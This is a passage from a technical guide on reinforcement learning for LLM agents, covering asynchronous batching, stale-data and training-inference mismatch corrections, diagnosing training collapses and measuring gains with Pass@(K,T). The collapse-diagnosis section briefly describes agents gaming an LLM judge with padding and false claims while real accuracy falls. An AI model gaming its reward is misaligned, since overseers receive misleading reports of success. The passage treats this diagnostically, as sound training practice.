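Asynchronous training can change which tasks the agent learns from. *MintAct*, from Apple, describes joint training on mobile and desktop tasks, where the time per attempt can differ tenfold between kinds of task. If two kinds with a tenfold difference had the same number of environments, about 91% of finished attempts would come from the faster kind. Discarding groups whose attempts all earn the same reward can skew the mix further, because some kinds of task produce varied rewards more often than others.

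Apple's trainer therefore fills each batch of 64 groups with 32 from each kind of task. If one kind gets a full batch ahead, its workers pause so that they don't generate attempts the trainer would throw away. A kind whose groups all have equal rewards could block training forever, so after a set wait the trainer fills the batch from the other kind. Quotas restore the mix, but the slower environments then limit training speed unless the team adds more of them.

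These quotas don't balance short and long attempts at the same kind of task. If workers draw refund cases from one shared list, the balance mostly corrects itself, since every attempt eventually finishes and enters a batch. That no longer holds if the trainer discards old data. *GLM-5* describes a rule that drops an attempt if the oldest policy version that generated any of it is too many updates behind. With an update every five minutes and a limit of three updates, the trainer would discard every attempt longer than 20 minutes. The agent would then learn nothing from its slowest cases, which are probably among the hardest.

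### Small changes over ten thousand tokens

An old attempt is a sample from the wrong policy. The exact correction multiplies its contribution by the probability of the whole attempt under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The environment's terms cancel, which leaves the product of the importance ratios of all the tokens that the model wrote:

$$\omega_i = \prod_{k:\, m_{i,k}=1} \rho_{i,k}$$

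Suppose each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely. Then

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

and this attempt would outweigh everything else in its batch. If each ratio were 0.999 instead, the weight would be about 0.00005 and the attempt would hardly count.

Real ratios lie on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel, but the product still varies widely. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, weighting $N$ attempts of $T$ tokens each gives about as much information as

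$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx N e^{-Ts^2}$$

attempts from the current policy. For 10,000 tokens and typical changes of 1%, 37% of the information survives. At 3%, it would take about 8,000 old attempts to replace one fresh one.

PPO and GRPO avoid this by clipping each token's ratio separately. Li and colleagues, who developed RTPO, point out that this correction differs from the exact one. In the example above, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 leaves each ratio of 1.001 unchanged, so each token gets a weight of 1.001 even though the whole attempt has become 22,000 times as likely.

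The token ratio corrects for how often the current policy would write a token after a given history, but not for how often it would reach that history. Suppose the refund agent used to find orders by email address and now mostly uses order numbers. Old attempts still contain many email searches, and their later turns get nearly full weight in the update, although the current agent rarely reaches such situations. Leaving out this correction keeps the variance manageable, but the resulting bias grows as the current policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

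Limiting staleness keeps the ratios close to 1. Besides discarding old attempts, a trainer can limit the queue of finished attempts waiting for an update, as MOLT does, and send new weights to the rollout software more often. MOLT briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues every unfinished response. Apple's trainer lets each response finish first, so the version changes only between turns. In both systems, one attempt can mix several versions of the policy, so the trainer must use the probability recorded when each token was sampled.

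### The same weights, different probabilities

A token's probability can differ between generation and training even if the model hasn't been updated in between. Most trainers generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the program and can also depend on how many requests the GPU is processing together.

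The combined ratio separates into two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{rollout}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{train}}}}_{\text{staleness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{rollout}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{rollout}}$ is the probability that the inference software recorded, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\mathrm{train}}$ is the one that the training software computes with the same weights. Suppose the token that opens the refund call had a recorded probability of 0.10, the trainer computes 0.08 for the same weights, and after an update it computes 0.09. The staleness ratio is 1.125, the mismatch ratio is 0.8, and their product is 0.9. (This assumes that both programs read the same tokens in the same context. Changed token IDs or a shortened history would add further errors.)

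Ordinary clipping of the staleness ratio doesn't account for the mismatch. Apple's trainer therefore clips the staleness ratio and separately multiplies each token's update by the mismatch ratio, capped at 2. The cap prevents a few tokens on which the programs disagree strongly from dominating the update.

GLM-5's developers correct for both at once. Because the policy can change several times during an attempt, recomputing the old probabilities would mean storing many old versions of a very large model. They use the recorded probability directly and set

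$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{rollout}}}, \qquad f(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < r < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each token's update is then $f(r)\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

This removes every token outside the limits, whether the update would raise or lower its probability. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it removes a token from a failed attempt with a ratio of 9, whereas ordinary clipping would keep it. But it also removes a useful token from a successful attempt if the token's ratio has fallen to 0.5, although PPO would raise its probability again. GLM-5's developers accept that bias and report more stable training.

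### When a rounding error changes the expert

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to mismatch. At each layer, a router scores many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can make the inference software choose one expert and the training software another. Different weights then process the token, so the error is no longer tiny, and it affects every later layer.

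In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' raw scores for possible next tokens. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences stayed small. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and these grew as the programs selected different experts at more layers.

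Routing replay records which experts the model used during generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. Hu and colleagues used it with GLM-5.2, a model of 753 billion parameters. Over 28 updates, the average gap between the log-probabilities from the generation program and the trainer stayed at or below 0.0012, and a filter meant to remove attempts with excessive mismatch removed none. The run was short and the reward stayed level, so it tests whether the two programs agree but provides little evidence about learning. Replay matches only the choice of experts, so ordinary rounding differences remain.

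GLM-5 has a similar problem in its attention mechanism, which selects 2,048 earlier entries for each token to read. Storing that many choices per token would take too much space and network traffic, so the developers switched to a selection function that always gives the same result for the same input. With faster functions without this property, performance fell drastically after only a few updates.

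### Training without any mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether these small differences matter by removing them. The paper presents VeXact, a rollout program that uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in a fixed order, whatever the batch size. Its probabilities match the trainer's exactly, but it runs somewhat slower.

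With the usual software, the inference program and the trainer gave most tokens nearly equal probabilities, but some differences could be large. In one Qwen3-8B answer, the inference program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a blank line. In training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest difference in log-probability was close to 1, so one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

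Mismatch alone can ruin a training run. The cleanest test of this used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which ruled out staleness. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on maths problems with vLLM improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact instead of vLLM, the same training reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

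The researchers then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. With vLLM, both usual ways of obtaining the old probability failed:

- When the trainer recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and finally collapsed to almost zero. The ratio ignored the mismatch because both of its probabilities came from the trainer.
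- When the trainer used the recorded probability, the reward fell to about 0.4. The denominator was now right, but the trainer still computed the gradient with its own version of the policy, and a change that raises a token's probability there may not raise it in the inference software.

Runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model also stayed stable only with VeXact. To support the second explanation, the paper reports that over the first ten updates, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one token can easily move another's probability in the wrong direction.

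The paper also cites Marek and Ryabinin (2026), who found that corrections that handle stale data, such as PPO's clipping, fail under numerical mismatch caused by rounding.

### Which corrections held up

Of the corrections tested against VeXact, the best one caps each token's mismatch ratio and also rejects a whole response if its total mismatch over all tokens is too large. Training with both closely followed the VeXact run. Rejecting responses by their mismatch ratio alone was less effective, and rejecting them by the combined ratio, which also includes the policy's intended changes, was worse.

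These experiments used single maths answers, so the cap and the rejection rule need more care with agents. A score that adds up mismatch over tokens tends to grow with length, so a threshold that suits an 8,000-token answer could reject most 50,000-token attempts, even if the mismatch per token is the same.

Yu and colleagues compared more corrections but had no zero-mismatch reference. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems, with three seeds for each method. The table shows average accuracy (in per cent) on five maths benchmarks.

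| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact mismatch ratio for each token | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Ratio capped at a fixed value | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens masked on both sides (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Whole responses rejected | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| One ratio per response (GSPO) | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
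| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

IcePop, which masks tokens whose ratio is too high or too low, resembles GLM-5's rule but applies only to the mismatch ratio. On the first model, it raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points over no correction. On the other two models, no method gained more than 1.6 points, and results often varied by around half a point between seeds. GSPO, which averages the logarithms of the token ratios over a response, left the first model no better than before training but came second on the third. The sequence-level methods were not reliably better than the token-level ones.

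CIS is Yu and colleagues' own method. They found that the programs' disagreement, measured in log-odds, has about the same spread for confident and uncertain tokens. The same disagreement changes the ratio much more for an uncertain token, so a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. CIS instead uses the weight

$$w = \min\big(k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

where $k$ is the mismatch ratio, $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, and $\lambda$ is 2.3. The cap is 1.23 for a token with probability 0.9 and 3.07 for one with probability 0.1. CIS had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was 0.4 to 0.9 points, too little to settle which is better with three seeds.

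The details of the cap matter more than these averages suggest. On the first model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced accuracy from 31.4% to 8.9%. Adding a lower limit to CIS that raised small weights reduced it from 34.8% to 6.0%. A token has a small ratio when the trainer assigns it a lower probability than the inference software did. IcePop removes the most extreme of these tokens, whereas the lower limit increases their weight.

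For a new agent, matching the two programs and replaying the routing are good first steps because they reduce the error itself. A token-level correction can then handle the remaining error. A team could also use VeXact to choose the thresholds by comparing a short run with an exact one.

### One attempt per task

Even in an asynchronous system, GRPO can't use a group of attempts until the slowest one finishes. Suppose 90% of refund attempts take 3 minutes and 10% take 30. In groups of eight, 57% contain at least one slow attempt, and a quick attempt waits an average of 14 minutes for the rest of its group to finish. The processors can work on other groups in the meantime, so the main drawback is that finished attempts become more out of date with each model update.

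Single-rollout methods such as FlashREINFORCE and SAO, introduced earlier, avoid that wait. Hu and colleagues used FlashREINFORCE to train a 30-billion-parameter agent that could call a Python tool for up to ten turns. With data about eight updates old, its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 46.4% at update 50 to 66.4% at update 1,450, and it stayed within about three points over the last 450 updates. They had no matching GRPO run, so we can't tell how much time training without groups saved. The 2.40-fold speed-up doesn't measure this either, because it compares asynchronous with synchronous training.

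FlashREINFORCE's batch-wide baseline also adds noise when tasks differ in difficulty, just as GRPO's fixed baseline does within a long attempt. If the agent succeeds at 90% of simple refunds and the batch average is 50%, the squared gap adds 0.16 to an outcome variance of 0.09. A single-rollout trainer therefore needs more attempts or a good critic to get an equally clear signal, and this uses up some of the time saved.

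## Recognising and repairing a training collapse

The mismatch experiments in the previous section ended in collapse, but a faulty reward, a tight context limit or a confusing chat format can produce much the same fall in the reward curve. To find the cause, a trainer has to compare several curves, read some attempts and test one explanation at a time.

### Which signals move first

Suppose the refund agent's success rate reaches 60% and then starts to fall. The table lists the curves to check, roughly in the order they tend to change.

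| Curve | Warning sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of rewards within a group | Falls while many tasks still fail | Often early |
| Share of malformed calls | Rises from near zero | Before a collapse in the call format |
| Entropy | Changes suddenly, or falls while the reward is flat | Often early, but with false alarms |
| Response length | Hits the limit, or shrinks sharply | Varies with the cause |
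| Turns and tool calls per attempt | Fall towards one | With the reward |
| KL drift from the reference model | Jumps and stays high | With the reward |
| Gradient size | Spikes, or drops almost to zero | Usually late |

Much of the evidence on the order in which signs of collapse appear comes from Wang and colleagues' RAGEN runs. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradient also began to spike. On Bandit, a one-turn game of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, the spread bottomed out around step 70, the average reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. Runs were unlikely to recover once the gradient spiked. On Sokoban, however, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so the drop in spread was not an early sign of collapse.

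A smaller spread in rewards can also mean that the agent has learned the task. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.22 at success rates of both 5% and 95%. The Frozen Lake agent was close to its best when its spread fell.

Entropy is even harder to interpret. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that also earn reward for making correct predictions. Its warning rule requires falling entropy, almost perfect predictions and attempts of nearly maximum length, which together preceded the downturn by 15 to 30 steps. Low entropy alone gave false alarms. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The rule doesn't cover collapses in which attempts stay short, and its thresholds come from only four collapsed runs.

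A coding agent described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) collapsed with quite different training curves. Between steps 17 and 25, its average number of turns fell from nine to one and its reward dropped to about a tenth. Entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230 over the run, and the gradient had no clear trend. Agreement between the generation and training software fell below 0.95 only at step 21, after the collapse had begun, so the mismatch may have been a consequence of it. Sandbox set-up never failed in more than 1.6% of attempts, so an infrastructure fault is unlikely.

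The gradient can also vanish. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model's gradient fell from about 0.15 to 0.003 during the fifth round of training, a drop that an alarm set only for spikes would not have detected. The four attempts in each group had become nearly identical and earned the same reward.

### Reasoning that ignores the task

Wang and colleagues compared early and late attempts in RAGEN and found that fixed phrases had replaced varied reasoning, a pattern they call the "Echo Trap". Training reinforces a phrase that happened to precede success, the agent repeats it, and the next batch contains more copies to reinforce. On Sokoban, the average length of the agent's reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A refund agent in this state might begin every attempt by saying that the customer is entitled to a refund,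 before it has read the order.

Their repair trains only on tasks with a wide spread of rewards, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the widest spread extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse altogether. GRPO benefited less. Most of these runs used a 0.5-billion-parameter model on small games, and the 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop didn't collapse even without the repair.

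Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, confirm that a low spread of rewards is harmful, but they revise the role of entropy. An agent's reasoning can stay varied while ignoring the task, which they call template collapse. If $X$ is what the agent has read and $Z$ is its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$, which entropy curves measure, is how much the reasoning varies for a single input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is how much the reasoning reveals about the input. If the refund agent picks at random from the same ten stock openings for every customer, its entropy can be high even though its opening reveals nothing about the case.

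A trainer can estimate the mutual information from attempts it already has. It computes the probability of each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch, then counts how often the prompt that produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With eight tasks, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' runs, this matching rate fell well before the success rate, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, a related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Since +0.39 is modest, a low matching rate doesn't prove collapse, but it is a reason to read the attempts.

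Reasoning became shorter in all eight settings examined, including a Sokoban run that already used the repair, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't identify the problem.

The repair again selects tasks by their spread of rewards. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the average best success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, it added 9.0 percentage points on Sokoban but subtracted 3.0 on Frozen Lake. A more direct test sorted the tasks by spread and trained a separate model on each quarter. Success and mutual information both fell steadily from the quarter with the widest spread to the narrowest.

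The repair stopped helping on Frozen Lake when at least 80% of the movement was random, probably because luck then caused most of the spread. The two RAGEN studies share their test games, several researchers and much of their software, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

### Turns with neither a tool call nor an answer

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to solve maths problems with Python. Training was smooth when the model could write only one response, but with several turns the gradient spiked and performance collapsed. The failed attempts often contained "void turns", which had neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Some of these turns stopped halfway through a program, and others repeated the same text.

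Their explanation starts with the tool's output, which can look very different from the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model becomes less certain and sometimes samples a very unlikely token. That token enters the context and makes the next turn stranger still. Unlikely tokens also produce large gradients. For a sampled token $c$, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is proportional to

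$$\rho\,|\hat{A}|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_v P(v)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio, $P$ gives the current probabilities and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. If only two tokens are possible, the square root is 0.014 when the sampled token has probability 0.99 and 1.40 when it has probability 0.01. In a failed attempt, a large ratio can magnify this further, because ordinary clipping sets no upper limit there.

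If an attempt contains a void turn, SimpleTIR excludes the whole attempt from the loss. The table gives each method's best score (in per cent) within 1,000 updates.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
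| Leave out attempts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Stopping an attempt at a void turn and counting it as a failure helped much less than leaving the attempt out of training. Xue and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, since the penalty for failure also falls on the good turns before the void one. They expect this to push an agent towards answering in a single turn, as the LEGO-RL agent ended up doing.

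That later case fits the explanation but doesn't test the filter. The numerical mismatch described in the previous section is another possible cause, because it also affects uncertain tokens most. The filter may work partly by removing those tokens. Comparing runs with and without the filter, both on exactly matched software, could separate the two explanations.

The definition of a void turn would have to change for the refund agent, because a message that asks the customer for her order number is useful even though it contains no tool call or final answer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their indicator may not work for other kinds of task.

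### When tool-call markers take over

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues traced a collapse to the markers that separate tool calls from ordinary text. They ran GRPO experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from BFCL-V3. A third were ordinary, a third lacked a necessary function, and a third lacked a parameter. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if it passed checks on both the final state and the sequence of calls.

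They sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing markers and valid contents.
- A healthy response is ordinary text that contains no tool markers and ends properly.
- A polluted output contains stray or incomplete markers.
- A collapsed output contains little except the marker that ends the turn, sometimes just after one that opens a tool call.

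When trained with GRPO alone, Qwen2.5 at first kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then fragments of tool markers began to appear in its replies, and eventually collapsed outputs dominated. The reward dropped suddenly, while KL drift jumped and stayed high. A refund agent in this state would open a tool call and end its turn without naming a tool.

Hao and colleagues conclude that training had amplified the control tokens while the model's skill at using tools survived. Their best evidence comes from ACEBench, a separate tool-use benchmark. The collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored zero there in the call format it had trained with, but 24.8% in ACEBench's own format, close to its 26.0% before training. However, the untrained model had solved none of the multi-turn tasks in that format, so the test shows only that its skill at simpler tasks survived, not that reinforcement learning had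 taught it anything.

They then tried adding supervision at different times. One option was to run SFT before reinforcement learning. Another was to change each group of eight attempts during reinforcement learning, either by replacing one attempt with a correct solution or by giving the model a hint in two of them. Interleaving alternated periods of GRPO with SFT on correct solutions to the questions that every attempt had failed. For Qwen2.5, the GRPO periods lasted 50, 100 and 150 steps. Another interleaved version added GPT-5 mini's written analyses of the agent's attempts.

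The table gives average scores in per cent at the end of training. The last two columns are for Qwen2.5 on ACEBench.

| Training | Qwen2.5, BFCL | Qwen3, BFCL | New tasks, familiar format | New tasks, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT only | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Correct solutions mixed in | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
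| Hints mixed in | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Interleaved SFT | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Interleaved SFT with analyses | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Of the versions that used reinforcement learning, only the interleaved ones clearly improved BFCL scores for both models. For Qwen2.5, GRPO after SFT scored only half a point higher than SFT alone. The mixed versions trained the policy on text it hadn't written under the same conditions. With hints, for example, the model wrote its attempt after reading the hint, but the update removed the hint from the context. A trainer makes the same kind of error when it ignores a shortened history.

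Interleaving lowered Qwen2.5's score in the unfamiliar format from 26.0% to 8.8% or 12.0%, and SFT alone reduced it to zero. This drop may be acceptable for a refund agent that will always use the same harness. If the shop expects to change its tool format, the training examples should include several formats.

A formatting mismatch may be a simpler explanation for why SFT followed by GRPO failed on Qwen3. Qwen3 normally writes a reasoning block before it acts. To turn reasoning off, Hao and colleagues inserted an empty block before each action during reinforcement learning, but their SFT examples had no such block. They blame this inconsistency for the collapse. They also removed the empty block before each update, so the trainer may have computed probabilities in a different context from the one the model had when it acted.

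These results may not apply to larger models, since both models tested had fewer than two billion parameters. Qwen2.5 also started with a success rate of only 3.5%. The scores come from the last checkpoint, so a run that collapsed counts as a failure even if an earlier checkpoint was usable. Even models this small don't always collapse. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on BFCL's basic tasks, described earlier, GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B from 16.3% to 22.3%.

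Larger models also collapse, but the 30-billion-parameter cases in this section and the previous one involved near-identical attempts or numerical mismatch, not tool markers. The diagnostic method applies to larger models better than the scores do, because a trainer can count the four output states in every batch and test a collapsed model in another call format at any model size.

### Long searches that run out of context

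A search agent can stop learning because its attempts don't fit within the token limit. This happened in Nong and colleagues' LexiHorizon run with the 64,000-token limit, described earlier, where the rate of cut-off attempts points to the limit as the cause. Reward and entropy also fell to near zero in that run, so a trainer who looked only at those two curves might suspect a loss of variety and try an entropy bonus.

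After that run, the agent's accuracy on XBench was 22.8%, less than half its score before training. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens wasn't enough by itself. The successful version also kept only the five most recent tool outputs in full and replaced older ones with a short marker, while keeping all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls in the context. When the researchers kept every tool output, the training reward stayed flat and the agent finished below its starting score on all three benchmarks.

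Removing old outputs cut the total context by 79.1% in tests. The agent trained this way averaged 54.9 tool calls per attempt, compared with 29.5 for the agent that kept everything. Because the context was smaller in both training and testing, we can't tell from the final scores whether removing outputs made learning steadier or made the context easier to read at test time. The flat reward curve is better evidence that the old outputs interfered with training.

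Deleting an output can also delete evidence for the answer. Nong and colleagues found 55 attempts where this happened. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded the evidence in its reasoning. The evidence was lost in the other 11, all of which were among the 32 attempts with more than 40 tool calls. A refund agent should therefore write the order number and amount in its reasoning before the order record is deleted.

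### Whether to penalise drift and low entropy

Trainers disagree about two common safeguards, the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens.

In RAGEN, removing the KL penalty raised success rates and prolonged stable training. *ECHO* (2026) also sets the KL coefficient to zero so that the policy can explore. RAGEN-2 offers a possible reason the penalty can hurt. Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied. The gradient from the reward grew with this variation, but the combined gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. When a task's rewards are almost equal, those two terms therefore dominate the update, and they push the reasoning in the same general direction whatever the task. Changing their strength altered entropy but rarely made the reasoning depend more on the input, and too much pressure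 towards high entropy caused collapse.

The case for an entropy bonus is strongest in long searches. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes attempts of more than 75 turns, in which an early choice determines which sources the agent can reach later. Even in these searches, the trainer applies a strong bonus only after entropy has fallen for some time and the reward has stopped rising, because using one from the start could interfere with learning from early successes. It then restores the weights and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse, and continues with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Since both settings change together, the lower learning rate may account for part of any recovery.

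There is less evidence that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Hao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so we can infer little from their failed runs about a stronger penalty. In *Deep Research as Rubric*, the penalty pulled the collapsed model back towards its reference, but the model didn't start learning again.

A reasonable first step is to leave tasks whose attempts all received the same reward out of the whole update, including the penalties, before tuning the two coefficients. A KL penalty may still be useful when a language model judges the attempts, because it slows the agent's learning of behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts.

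### From symptom to repair

| Curves | Attempts | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls and KL drift jump | Stray markers, empty calls | Amplified control tokens | Try another call format | Return to an earlier checkpoint and interleave SFT |
| Reward spread falls while tasks still fail | The same phrases for every customer | Reasoning ignores the task | Match reasoning to prompts | Train on tasks with mixed results |
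| Gradient spikes | Void turns, very unlikely tokens | Drift after tool output, or numerical mismatch | Compare with exactly matched software | Filter void turns, or correct the mismatch |
| Cut-offs rise, then tool calls drop | Searches end without an answer | Context limit too tight | Make a short run with a higher limit | Raise the limit and remove old outputs |
| Gradient and reward spread approach zero | Nearly identical attempts | Lost variety | Compare attempts within each group | Return to a checkpoint with varied attempts |
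| Training reward rises, outside scores fall | Padding, false claims | Gamed reward | Score the attempts independently | Correct the reward |

A masking error, stale data and a gamed reward can all produce the same fall in real performance. Suppose the refund agent's success on held-out tasks drops from 60% to 35% over 100 updates. The team recently changed the harness, collects attempts asynchronously and uses a language model as the judge, so all three causes are plausible.

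The quickest check is to rescore 200 recent training attempts with the database script. If the judge passed 140 of them but only 70 are correct refunds according to the script, the agent is exploiting the judge. The training reward can still look excellent when this happens. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *Deep Research as Rubric*, the training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 by the fourth round, but the average score on outside agent tasks fell from 51.1 after the third round to 22.7 after the fourth.

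If the judge and the script agree, the trainer can run the mask checks described earlier. For example, if the loss covers all 3,000 tokens of the refund attempt in which the model wrote 300, the mask is missing.

Staleness takes longer to test. The trainer can restore a checkpoint from before the decline and make two short runs on the same tasks, one using old attempts as before and the other waiting for fresh attempts before every update. If only the run with old attempts declines, staleness is the likely cause. Repeating both runs with another random seed would make this more certain.

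| Check | Masking error | Stale data | Gamed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compared with database script | They agree | They agree | The judge passes more attempts |
| Tokens in the loss | Include tool output, or miss the model's own text | Only the model's text | Only the model's text |
| Run with fresh attempts only | Still declines | Decline stops or slows | Still declines |
| Repair | Correct the mask | Limit the age of attempts | Use the database script as the reward |

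There may be more than one fault, so the trainer should complete all three checks even if the first finds a problem. After the repair, the trainer should restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline, because correcting the mask or the judge doesn't undo earlier updates to the weights.

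## Testing what the training has improved

Suppose the refund agent trains without collapsing and its success rate on hard cases rises from 37% to 55%. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the agent now solves cases it never solved before or more reliably solves ones it previously solved only some of the time. The numbers also depend on how many turns the test allowed, because an agent that corrects its own mistakes needs more turns than one that gets the case right immediately.

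### Counting attempts and turns

Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts at a task succeeds within $T$ turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced it to separate these possibilities. To estimate it for one task, a tester runs the agent $n$ times with a limit of $T$ turns, counts the $c$ successes and computes

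$$\mathrm{Pass}@(K,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all failed. With two successes in eight attempts and $K = 4$, the fraction is 15/70, so Pass@(4,T) is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

The tester calculates Pass@(K,T) for each task, then averages over tasks. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, Pass@(K,T) is 50% for every $K$. Treating every task as having a 50% success rate would wrongly give 94% for four attempts.

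Now suppose that before training, the refund agent completes a hard case without a mistake 30% of the time and, given enough turns, recovers from 10% of its mistakes. After training, it avoids mistakes only 25% of the time but recovers from 40% of them. If five turns leave no time for recovery and 20 turns leave plenty, the success rates in per cent are:

| Agent | 5 turns, one attempt | 5 turns, four attempts | 20 turns, one attempt | 20 turns, four attempts |
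|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 76 | 37 | 84 |
| After training | 25 | 68 | 55 | 96 |

The trained agent outperforms the untrained one when allowed 20 turns, but a shop that allowed only five turns would do better with the untrained agent.

A high $K$ helps to diagnose what a model can do, but the shop can't let four agents issue refunds and keep the best result. For deployment, the chance that every attempt succeeds matters more. At a success rate of 55%, four attempts all succeed only 9% of the time.

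### Whether training extends the model's reach

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on single answers, using large values of $K$, the number of attempts. On maths, code and visual problems, the trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $K$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths set, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised one-attempt success on the training set from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 attempts fell.

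The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the base model's score, they read its correct answers to the hardest school maths questions it had solved. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's solutions raised success at every $K$. Yue and colleagues suggested that multi-turn interaction might also let reinforcement learning take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

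Making existing behaviour more frequent can look like a new ability on long tasks. If a task needs ten correct decisions and the model gets each right half the time, one attempt succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and 128 attempts contain a success only 12% of the time. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 80%, a success in 128 attempts is almost certain. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no task is strictly out of reach with unlimited attempts. It therefore only makes sense to ask whether training has added an ability for a stated number of attempts, $K$.

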